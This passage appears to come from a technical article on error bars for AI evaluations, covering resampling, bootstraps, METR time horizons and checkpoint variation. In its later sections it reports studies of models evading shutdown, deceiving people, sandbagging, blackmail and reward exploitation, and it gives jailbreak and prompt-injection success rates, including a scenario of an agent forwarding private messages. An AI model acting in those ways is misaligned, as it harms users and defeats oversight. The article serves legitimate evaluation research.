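| ρ | 3 answers | 5 answers | 10 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 40 |
| 0.33 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The best number of answers per prompt, K, also depends on cost. If a new prompt costs c times as much as sampling and grading one answer, the variance for a fixed budget is smallest when K is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). For example, if a prompt costs $5 to write, an answer costs 10 cents and ρ is 0.5, the best K is about 7. If the developer already has a large stock of unused prompts, c is close to zero and one answer per prompt is best.

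Researchers can estimate ρ from a pilot run. Engineers at Indeed recommend starting with three or five answers per item, and they used five in a study of MMLU-Pro's mathematics and biology questions. They compared prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that asked for a direct answer. For each of five small open models, they calculated ρ for the difference in correctness between the two prompt styles.

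On mathematics, Gemma 3 12B had a ρ of 0.89 because step-by-step reasoning helped consistently on the same questions. Five runs narrowed its interval by 3% compared with one run. Qwen 3 8B had a ρ of 0.02, and five runs narrowed its interval by 54%. Its accuracy was almost equal in the two styles, at 90.5% and 91.5%, so most of the small differences on individual questions were due to chance. Because ρ is a share of the variance, a model can have a low ρ without being erratic if its total variance is small.

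Repeated answers also distinguish a model that always fails on the same 5% of tasks from one that fails on a different 5% each time. With a single answer per task, the two look alike. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times for this reason, and the Princeton researchers used five runs. Developers can work on the first model's fixed set of failures, but they cannot predict which task the second will fail next.

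### Removing chance without resampling

If a multiple-choice test requires the model to answer in its first token (the first word or piece of a word), the tester can read the probability the model gives each option instead of sampling an answer. The probability of the correct option is pᵢ, so the within-item part, W, disappears and only B/n remains. With uniform difficulty, this reduces the variance by two-thirds, the same as unlimited resampling. The method does not work when the model reasons before answering, because its final answer then depends on the reasoning it happened to sample.

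Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, as another way to remove chance, unless the tester wants to study the model at the new temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model that chooses between two answers always picks the more probable one. A prompt with a 30% chance of failure at the normal temperature then never fails, and one with a 70% chance always does. If the failure probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 before, rounding each to 0 or 1 triples the variance between questions, which resampling cannot reduce, from 1/12 to 1/4.

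The rounding can also bias the score. If the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly across questions from one third to 1, average accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. The bias can be worse in a safety test. If every prompt is a two-way choice with a 30% chance of a harmful answer, a test at temperature zero will record no failures.

In practice, a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Indeed set the temperature to zero for every call in the MMLU-Pro study, and the answers still varied between runs. Hardware and the way a server groups requests can change the output, and the study also allowed its calls to go to different providers.

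### Pooling every answer

If a tester treats all K × n answers as independent, the calculated variance is too small by a factor equal to the design effect. With uniformly distributed difficulty and ten answers per item, the design effect is 4, so the confidence interval is half as wide as it should be. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true generalized failure rate only about 67% of the time. With 100 answers per item, the interval is almost six times too narrow and contains the true rate about 26% of the time.

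Sampling more answers per prompt makes this error worse. As K grows, the pooled standard error approaches zero, while the real one approaches √(B/n). A developer who answers 100 prompts 10,000 times each could report a failure rate to a hundredth of a percentage point, even though a different 100 prompts might give a rate several points higher.

When every item has the same number of answers, Miller's method of computing the standard error from the item averages corrects the error. The spread of those averages already includes both B, because items differ in difficulty, and W/K, because each average contains some sampling noise.

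### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap, with each item as a cluster, gives nearly the same interval without a formula. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw n items at random from the n in the test, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For every item drawn, keep all K of its answers.
3. Recompute the score from this new set of answers.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
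5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed scores as the 95% interval.

With 100 prompts, each redraw leaves out about 37 of them. If a few prompts cause most of the failures, some redraws will contain several copies of them and others will contain none, so the recomputed scores will vary widely. This variation shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts.

A different procedure keeps every item and redraws only the answers within each. Its interval describes how much the score on these items would change if the model answered them again, which is the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. For the developer with 100 prompts, this procedure gives roughly the 0.5-point standard error for benchmark accuracy, while redrawing prompts gives the 1.6-point standard error for generalized accuracy. If each item has only one answer, every redraw is identical and the interval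 shrinks to a single point.

Redrawing the items and then redrawing the answers within each item makes the interval too wide. The item averages already contain the sampling noise W/K, and the second redraw adds almost the same amount again. Engineers at Indeed tested this scheme and several others on a simulated classifier with a true accuracy of 70%. They generated 2,000 datasets, each with 200 items and five answers per item, and redrew each dataset 5,000 times. For comparison, they simulated datasets with one answer per item.

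| What each redraw contains | Intervals that contained the true accuracy | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Items, each with its only answer | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Items, each with all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Items, then five redrawn answers for each | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Items, then one of the five answers for each | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Items, each with its most common answer | 0.0% | 8.9 |

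In the simulation, the second redraw widened the interval by 31%, but this exaggerates the usual effect because ρ was only about 0.025. The second redraw would widen the interval by about 11% with uniform difficulty and five answers, and by about 4% with a ρ of 0.5 and ten answers.

The last scheme in the table fails for a different reason. It measures how often the most common of five answers is right, which is more often than a single answer is right when each has a 70% chance of being right. Taking a majority can also lower the measured rate of harmful completions. If each completion of a prompt has a 30% chance of being harmful, a majority of three completions is harmful only 22% of the time, and a majority of five only 16%. A tester who records the majority outcome for each prompt understates the risk to a user who receives one completion. The majority is the right outcome to record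 only if the deployed system also takes a vote.

For a simple average, the bootstrap has little advantage over the standard error of the item averages, which gave 94.7% coverage and an equally narrow interval in the same simulation. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for such scores. It is more useful for measures whose standard error has no convenient formula, and Indeed prefers it because the same steps work for all of them. It still needs a reasonable number of items, because redrawing a handful of clusters gives intervals that are too narrow, as Qiu found for templates and repositories.

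*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that implements the cluster bootstrap. The library's *cluster_ci* function resamples whole clusters, and its results table has columns for the item and the repeat number. Chandrahas checked the bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated datasets and found coverage in the expected range. With 200 trials, the standard error of measured coverage is about 1.5 percentage points, so this check would detect a large error in coverage but not a small one. The library also includes the standard Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for proportions, which assume independent results. A user who applies either to a table of repeated answers will make the pooling error.

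### More than two levels

Many evaluations have a further level above the item. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, may attempt each task several times, and the tasks may come in families that share a codebase or type of problem. If there are F families with T tasks each and K runs of each task, the variance of the average score is

V(families)/F + V(tasks)/(FT) + V(runs)/(FTK)

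where the three variances measure differences between families, between tasks in a family, and between runs of a task. With 80 families, three tasks per family and eight runs per task, the divisors are 80, 240 and 1,920. The first term usually matters most unless families hardly differ. A cluster bootstrap for such a design redraws families and carries along all their tasks and runs.

Statistical models can instead estimate each part of the variance separately. Keller and colleagues demonstrated this in NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026) by fitting a generalized linear mixed model to results from 22 AI systems on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). In its simplest form, such a model has an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. Together, these determine the log-odds of a correct answer, which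 is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data.

The simple interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, and can be far too wide when there are many answers per question. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and each question is answered eight times, the variance of the question averages is 1/12 + 1/48. The 1/12 comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the 1/48 comes from variation among answers to the same question. Only the 1/48 is relevant to benchmark accuracy, so the interval is more than twice as wide as necessary. For generalized accuracy, NIST found that more trials per question made the estimate more precise, and that the mixed model gave similar estimates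 with even narrower intervals.

The mixed model also measures how much of the variation lies between questions. Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical statements are valid. Compared with the logic questions, the table questions differed more from one another, but the models' results on each one were more consistent from run to run. A tester would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the table task and from repeated answers on the logic task.

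The added precision depends on two added assumptions, that the model correctly describes how ability and difficulty combine and that the difficulties roughly follow the assumed distribution. Safety tests can violate the second assumption badly. If 95 prompts never cause a failure and five each cause a failure half the time, a single bell curve fits neither group well, and an estimate for new prompts depends heavily on the shape of the curve's tail. NIST notes that mixed models provide some means of checking their assumptions. With few failures, however, those checks rest on little data.

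### Very small agent evaluations

Agent evaluations are often too expensive to repeat many times. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper's framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, is for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 data points. It represents repeats within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, and it can include several AI models at once.

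HiBayES obtains usable estimates from so little data through partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each group towards the average of all groups. The move is larger for groups with fewer results. A beta-binomial model shows the arithmetic. Suppose failure rates across domains average 2%, with a ρ of 0.1 within domains, and an agent fails all three tests in a new domain. The Beta distribution with this average and ρ has parameters 0.18 and 8.82, so the estimated failure rate for the new domain is

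(3 + 0.18)/(3 + 9) = 27%

The three failures alone would give an estimated failure rate of 100%. The estimate of 27% is reasonable if the new domain resembles the others, but far too low if the agent has a specific weakness there. After 30 failures in 30 tests, the same calculation would still give only 77%. A full hierarchical model would also re-estimate how much domains differ, so it would move the estimate less towards the average. With few domains, though, that variation is uncertain, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior distribution (what the analyst assumes before seeing the data).

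The analyst must therefore choose a probability distribution for the results, a structure for the levels and a prior for each parameter. Luettgau and colleagues regard explicit priors as an advantage because readers can see the assumptions. They also recommend comparing alternative statistical models by how well they predict data. The analyst fits the models by simulation and must check that the simulation has converged. A beta version of Luettgau and colleagues' software handles much of this work.

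Luettgau and colleagues argue that the conventional practice of averaging repeats before analysis discards variation and makes overconfident conclusions more likely. This objection is mistaken for a simple test with the same number of answers per item, because sampling noise still contributes to the spread of the item averages, and the simulated intervals based on those averages had close to the stated coverage. The objection is stronger when some items have many more repeats than others, or when the tester wants separate estimates for many small domains.

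### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, has an evaluation with all three levels. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. When METR (2026) described the method in March, the suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. A model typically attempted each task eight times, and METR fitted a curve to show how the model's success rate declined as tasks became longer.

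The fitting procedure already limits the influence of repeated and similar results. It uses the success rate on each task, so eight attempts at one task do not count as eight tasks. It also weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4, compared with 1 for a family with a single task.

METR calculates a 95% interval for each AI model by redrawing families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It repeats this many times, each time recalculating the weights, refitting the curve and recording the new horizon. In January, METR (2026) gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

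Such intervals remain wide despite more than a thousand attempts per model, because repeated attempts at a task often have the same outcome. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if each mixed task had a success rate of exactly 50%, ρ would be about two thirds. Six runs, the number METR gives for these tasks, would then be equivalent to about 1.4 independent runs, and unlimited runs to only 1.5. The true ρ may be somewhat lower, since a task with a 90% success rate will often show six successes in six runs.

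The choice of tasks matters much more. When METR excluded the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the drop to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that contributes only five tasks. More attempts at the other tasks would not have reduced the estimate's dependence on these five.

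METR's procedure redraws at every level, so its intervals may be somewhat too wide, by the argument about redrawing twice. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalysed METR's public data, which included 24,008 runs of 228 tasks from 79 families, and redrew only whole families. It also checked every redraw for a failed curve fit, because a redraw can contain a set of tasks that no sensible curve fits. It excluded an interval from its counts if more than 5% of that interval's redraws failed.

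After the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, METR (2026) found that the new estimates generally fell within the existing intervals. This only partly tests the intervals, because the two versions share 155 tasks, which makes their estimates more likely to agree than estimates from two separate suites.

The number of families also overstates the evidence about the strongest models. These models succeed on nearly all short tasks, so their horizons depend mainly on the few families with long tasks. The suite described in March had no task longer than 30 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

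Redrawing tasks also leaves the shape of the fitted curve unchanged. METR tried reasonable alternatives, some of which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. One was a beta-binomial model in which attempts at a task share a success probability, with a ρ of 0.1 among tasks of the same length. The GPT-5 results suggest a much higher ρ. Correcting a mistake in METR's fitting procedure also lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Bootstrapping could not have revealed that mistake, because it affected every redraw.

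Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Increasing the horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. The new estimates also predicted held-out results better.

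The human times are another shared input. METR's bootstrap treats them as exact, although many are estimates or come from only a few people's attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals became 14% wider. That figure covers random errors, which partly cancel across tasks. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of about 2.3. However, the estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

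## Checkpoints and training runs of one model

During training, a developer regularly saves a copy of the model, known as a checkpoint. Consecutive checkpoints are almost the same model. If a run has 100,000 training steps and the developer saves a copy every 1,000, the last two checkpoints share the first 99,000 steps, and the final 1,000 make only small changes to the weights.

Suppose the last five checkpoints of a training run all pass a safety test. If the training data produced a model that answers harmful requests in some rare language, all five probably have that weakness, and a test without such requests misses it every time. The four extra passes mainly show that the last few thousand steps changed little. They are weak evidence of how the model would respond to other prompts, or of how a model from a second training run would behave.

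Pooling results from earlier checkpoints as though each were a new model makes the interval too narrow. If a tester instead examines one checkpoint and applies the result to the released model, the interval may be correct for that checkpoint, but it doesn't describe the released model.

Both mistakes are easy to see in data from *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026). The study gave the same 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. A second model judged whether each answer showed behaviour such as evading shutdown, deceiving people or hiding unwanted conduct. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, 25% of answers were judged to show such behaviour. The rate rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% in the released model.

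A tester who pooled all 1,216 results would report a rate of 31.7%, with an ordinary 95% interval of 29% to 34%. This interval is too narrow because every checkpoint answered the same tasks. It is also far above the released model's rate, for which Alparslan and colleagues give an interval of 5% to 20%. A tester who had only the step 800 checkpoint would have reported 22%, nearly twice the released model's rate. That error would have been on the cautious side, but a tester who stopped after supervised fine-tuning would have missed a rise to 38% in the next stage.

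Individual tasks changed more than these averages suggest. Between supervised fine-tuning and release, 13 tasks stopped producing the behaviour and three started. The published counts imply a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.46 between task outcomes at the first checkpoint and at later ones. Some of that disagreement comes from the judge model, since a second judge agreed with it on only 69% of labels on average.

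### Tests on a version that was not released

Developers often keep training a model while red teamers try to make it misbehave. The o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025) reports tests of two versions of the model. Outside red teamers compared a "near-final checkpoint" with GPT-4o and o1, and participants in a public jailbreaking contest attacked the same checkpoint, succeeding 3.6% of the time. OpenAI also used this checkpoint for two persuasion tests with human participants. The launched model had the same base model with "small incremental post training improvements", and OpenAI judged that the risk recommendations from the earlier tests "remain valid for the final release checkpoint". OpenAI ran its other evaluations on the launched model.

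OpenAI had relied even more on an earlier version when it tested o1. According to *Scope of testing*, a repost of part of that model's system card, both the external red teaming and the tests for dangerous capabilities used a near-final checkpoint.

OpenAI's judgement about o3-mini is defensible, because the base model had not changed and the automated refusal and jailbreak tests on the launched version would probably have revealed a large general loss of safety. But those tests consist mostly of known prompts, whereas red teamers look for new ones, so passing the tests is only indirect evidence of how the launched version would perform under red teaming.

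Modest further training can also change a model's safety substantially. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions that included no safety-related questions. Both models then fulfilled harmful requests substantially more often. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests that this happens because refusals are formulaic special cases among a model's outputs, which later training can easily overwrite. Neither result shows that o3-mini became less safe. OpenAI could have checked this directly by having red teamers repeat a random sample of their attacks on the launched model.

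System cards from 2026 still combine versions of a model. In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a check for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test. According to the passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, a "helpful-only" snapshot and the final model, and found no explicit sandbagging. If the four versions contributed equally, only about 250 transcripts came from the final model. The other 750 are evidence about it only to the extent that all four versions would sandbag alike.

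Anthropic also inspected cases where scores fell sharply between earlier and later checkpoints. This is a better use of checkpoints because a sudden loss of ability may be a sign of sandbagging.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from previous testing periods and added new rounds of automated red teaming. Rerunning old attacks tests whether earlier fixes still work. It cannot show how the model responds to attacks that were unknown at the time of those fixes, so the new rounds are also necessary.

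Test scores can also overstate reliability when developers use them to choose which checkpoint to release. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two training runs in which checkpoints passed between 14 and 19 items on a 19-item coding test. In each run, the team shipped a checkpoint with the run's highest score. If every checkpoint had the same 84% chance of passing each item, the best of 20 independent checkpoints would still pass 18 or 19 items about 98% of the time. Both real runs had consecutive checkpoints at 18 or above, which suggests some improvement. Even so, the highest score is likely to be too high, as is the safety score of a checkpoint chosen for its few failures, so a fair estimate requires testing the chosen checkpoint on new items.

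### Noise between checkpoints and between runs

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, defined several measures of how much a benchmark score varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model:

- Seed noise is the standard deviation of final scores across training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Each run's final score is an average over its last few checkpoints.
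- Data-order noise is the same quantity for runs that differ only in the order of the training documents.
- Total variation is the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next over a whole run, minus the average net improvement per checkpoint.
- Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise is the standard deviation of the scores of the last n checkpoints in a single run. For comparisons between benchmarks, they divide it by the average score.

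Heineman and colleagues compared these measures by training 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise predicted the other measures well across benchmarks, with an R² of 0.82 for seed noise, 0.86 for data-order noise and 0.95 for total variation. They therefore recommend it as a substitute, since it needs no extra training runs. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints.

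A high R² means that benchmarks whose scores vary more between checkpoints also tend to vary more between seeds, but the two kinds of variation can differ in size. A developer therefore cannot directly use the spread of the last few checkpoints as an error bar for retraining.

Averaging checkpoint scores does improve some predictions. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging the scores of the last checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 tasks.

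Retraining can move scores much more than that. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training data. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. They put the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at roughly twice that. Because the questions were fixed and the model always chose its most probable next word, neither the choice of questions nor random sampling of answers explains the 7.7-point range.

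Three runs are too few to measure this variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Two runs scored almost the same and the other did much worse, which looks more like an occasional failure than consistent variation between runs. If the standard deviation is 4.4 points, a study would need about 11 runs per method to detect a 6.3-point difference reliably, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference.

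Other behaviours in the same three runs varied by very different amounts. The model reasoned in Greek every time and at similar length in each run, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer who measures seed noise on an accuracy benchmark therefore cannot assume that refusals vary by the same amount.

Single runs also make useless changes look like improvements. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) tested a check that compared one training run before a code change with one run after. When the change only renamed a variable, the check accepted it as an improvement 8 times out of 20.

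### Refusal and misalignment across training runs

The error bar needs to include this variation if the claim is that a training method makes models safer, or that the next model trained the same way will be as safe. A developer who reports the failure rate of one released model can leave it out, because users will receive only that model.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in 150 models with a billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then ran the same safety training separately on two copies of each pretrained model. They sampled 20 completions from every model for each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

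When a single model's average was used as the estimate for its pretraining data, the standard error was 3.44 points. Each model gave about 64,000 completions, so random variation in sampling them could contribute at most 0.2 points. More completions would barely have reduced the standard error, but using three separate pretraining runs reduced it to 1.99 points.

Repeating only the safety training is less useful. Differences between pretraining runs accounted for 32% of the variance in the models' average rates, repeats of the safety training for 19%, and the data for the rest. These shares imply a ρ of 32/51, or about 0.63, for two models that share a pretraining run. Two such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.6. The shares have wide intervals, so these figures are rough.

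The prompts on which a model failed depended even more on its pretraining run. After correction for sampling noise, non-refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run and at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. The correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the models were trained on entirely different data. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the correlation was still only 0.844, because small differences in how the hardware computes can change the course of training.

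The 0.984 figure gives some support for applying one version's safety results to another version with the same base model. But Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the safety-training examples, while a developer who improves a near-final checkpoint trains it further.

Average refusal behaviour can be steadier than this prompt-level variation suggests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found it more stable within model families than between them. For example, unsafe responses on ToxiGen, a test about demographic groups, stayed below 0.12% from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes that one snapshot is reasonably representative of its family. That may hold for average rates on an easy test. But a rate so close to zero has little room to vary, and two models with equal averages can still fail on different prompts.

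The fine-tuning seed can also affect safety results. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times and tested the results on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% or 82% of them, depending on the seed. Their main conclusion, that fine-tuning made the models less safe, held for every combination of model and dataset. But in their comparison of sampling temperatures, a researcher with only one run per setting might have reached the opposite conclusion.

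Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to exploit faulty coding tests and measured broader misalignment, including blackmail and framing a colleague. Five runs started from the ordinary model and had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Four started from a model trained on synthetic documents that presented such exploits as acceptable, and scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The error bars in their main comparison pool evaluation samples from all the runs in a group, so they can understate the variation between runs.

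They therefore also compared the runs as whole units. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into a group of four and a group of five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four. If the documents had no effect, a split this extreme would have a probability of 1/126, or 0.008. The test uses only nine numbers, but it is the right one for a claim about the effect of the documents.

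Even the direction of an effect can differ between runs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), one training method reduced exploitation of faulty rewards by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points across runs. The behaviour increased in roughly 20% of the runs.

### What an ordered series is worth

Results that come in order, such as scores at successive checkpoints, usually have no natural clusters. Each one resembles its neighbours, and the resemblance fades with distance. Let φ be the lag-one correlation, which is the correlation between each result and the next. In the simplest case, results k places apart have a correlation of φ to the power k. If σ² is the variance of one result, the variance of the average of m results is

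(σ²/m) × [1 + 2 × Σₖ (1 − k/m)φᵏ]

where k runs from 1 to m − 1. When the series is long, the bracket approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), so the effective sample size is roughly

m(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

Twenty checkpoints with a φ of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent results. The full sum gives 2.8, because the approximation is slightly too low for short series. Saving checkpoints twice as often doesn't help, because φ between neighbours would rise to √0.8, or 0.89, and the approximation would still give 2.2 for the 40 checkpoints.

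The same correlation makes the last few checkpoints look too consistent. Heineman and colleagues calculate that nine checkpoints are enough to estimate checkpoint noise reasonably well, assuming the scores are independent. If φ were 0.8, the nine scores would tend to fall on the same side of the run's long-term level, and their standard deviation would be about 30% too small.

These formulas require a series that fluctuates around a stable level, which training often does not provide. The 16 rates from Alparslan and colleagues rise and then fall, and estimates of φ depend on how much of that movement an analyst treats as a trend:

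| Trend removed before estimating φ | φ | Effective number of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 | 3.4 |
| straight line | 0.45 | 6 |
| parabola | about 0 | about 16 |

Sixteen points are too few to show which row is right, and the formula does not account for the uneven spacing of the checkpoints. The useful quantities are the released model's own rate and the changes from stage to stage, not the average rate over this training run. Alparslan and colleagues analysed those changes by comparing checkpoints task by task.

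### The moving block bootstrap

An ordinary bootstrap redraws results one at a time, which destroys their order and makes them look independent. The statistician Hans Künsch proposed a remedy for ordered data in 1989, which is to redraw runs of consecutive results together. For a series of m results, the procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate any trend and subtract it, leaving the fluctuations around it.
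2. Choose a block length L and list every run of L consecutive fluctuations. The runs overlap, so there are m − L + 1 of them.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them end to end until the new series has m values.
4. Add the trend back and recompute the score.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

Within each block, neighbouring results keep their original correlation. At the joins they lose it, so short blocks make the interval too narrow. Long blocks preserve more of the correlation but leave few distinct pieces to redraw. If correlations fade as powers of φ, the length that best estimates the variance of an average is roughly the cube root of

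6φ²m/(1 − φ²)²

With a φ of 0.8, this gives a block length of about 22 for a year of daily results and about 8 for a series of 20 checkpoints. The 20 checkpoints therefore fill only two or three separate blocks. Even at the best block length, the bootstrap standard error for the checkpoints would on average be about half the true value. For the year of daily results, it would be only about 13% too small.

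If the analyst doesn't subtract the trend first, a redrawn series might contain several copies of an early, unsafe stretch of training and none of the later, safer one, so its average wouldn't describe any model that existed. Subtracting the trend prevents this only if the analyst chooses the right one. An overly flexible curve also removes real fluctuations, which narrows the interval.

Safety evaluations generally resample something other than blocks. OpenAI computed some of o3-mini's intervals by resampling attempts while keeping the questions fixed, and warned that this can understate uncertainty on very small datasets. Chang and colleagues resampled prompts or whole pretraining datasets. These methods suit their data better than blocks would, since neither had a long ordered series.

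Daily monitoring of a deployed model is a more natural use. Failures on neighbouring days may resemble each other because the same users return or the same jailbreak is circulating. If weekends differ from weekdays, blocks should cover whole weeks. The analyst should start a new series whenever the developer updates the model, because a block that spans an update mixes the behaviour of two versions.

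Long agent sessions have the same structure on a shorter timescale. An agent that misreads an instruction may repeat the error over its next 20 actions. A tester can use blocks of consecutive actions to compute an error bar for the failure rate within one long session. If the tester has many sessions and wants to predict behaviour in new ones, it is better to resample whole sessions with the cluster bootstrap.

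## Repeated red-team attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, so a low success rate for single attempts gives limited reassurance. Some developers therefore also report attack success within k attempts, the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts makes the model misbehave. In a scenario, for example, an agent might be summarizing an inbox while the attacker tries to make it forward private messages.

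A reader who knows only the success rate for one attempt, p, might calculate the rest. If every attempt succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the model would resist all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. Success within k attempts would then be

1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts on a single scenario, if p is that scenario's own success rate and the attempts do not influence each other. It overstates that chance when p is an average over scenarios that differ in vulnerability. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. Then p is 10%, and the average chance of at least one success stays at 10% however many attempts are made, but the formula gives 65% for ten attempts.

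When each scenario has a fixed success rate and the rates differ, the formula always overstates success within k attempts. A scenario with success rate pᵢ resists k attempts with probability (1 − pᵢ)^k, and a graph of this probability against pᵢ curves upwards. Its average across the scenarios is therefore higher than its value at the average rate, so more scenarios survive than the formula predicts.

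### Published success rates

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a benchmark in which Gray Swan, a security firm, tested the model with attacks written by expert red teamers. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. Many were prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

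The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that red-team attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 3.1% with one attempt and 20% within 15 attempts. The formula for independent attempts predicts 38% within 15.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes several more series. The table compares some of them with the formula. In the coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The browser test used attacks by professional red teamers, with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios.

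| Model and test | One attempt | k | Measured success within k | Predicted by 1 − (1 − p)^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 10% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt injection | 3.1% | 15 | 20% | 38% |
| Fable 5.1, prompt injection benchmark | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 78% | over 99.9% |
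| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 9% | 23% |

The prompt injection benchmark for Fable 5.1 is the only row where the formula matches the reported result. The published one-attempt rate of 0.1% would imply a 1.5% success rate within 15 attempts, but the card also reports five successes in 7,124 attempts, and that more exact rate of 0.07% implies 1.0%. This match does not show that the scenarios were equally vulnerable, because when successes are this rare, few scenarios have more than one, and the success rate within k attempts is close to k times p under almost any assumption. The success rate within 15 attempts ranged from 0.0% in tool use to 4.1% in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen.

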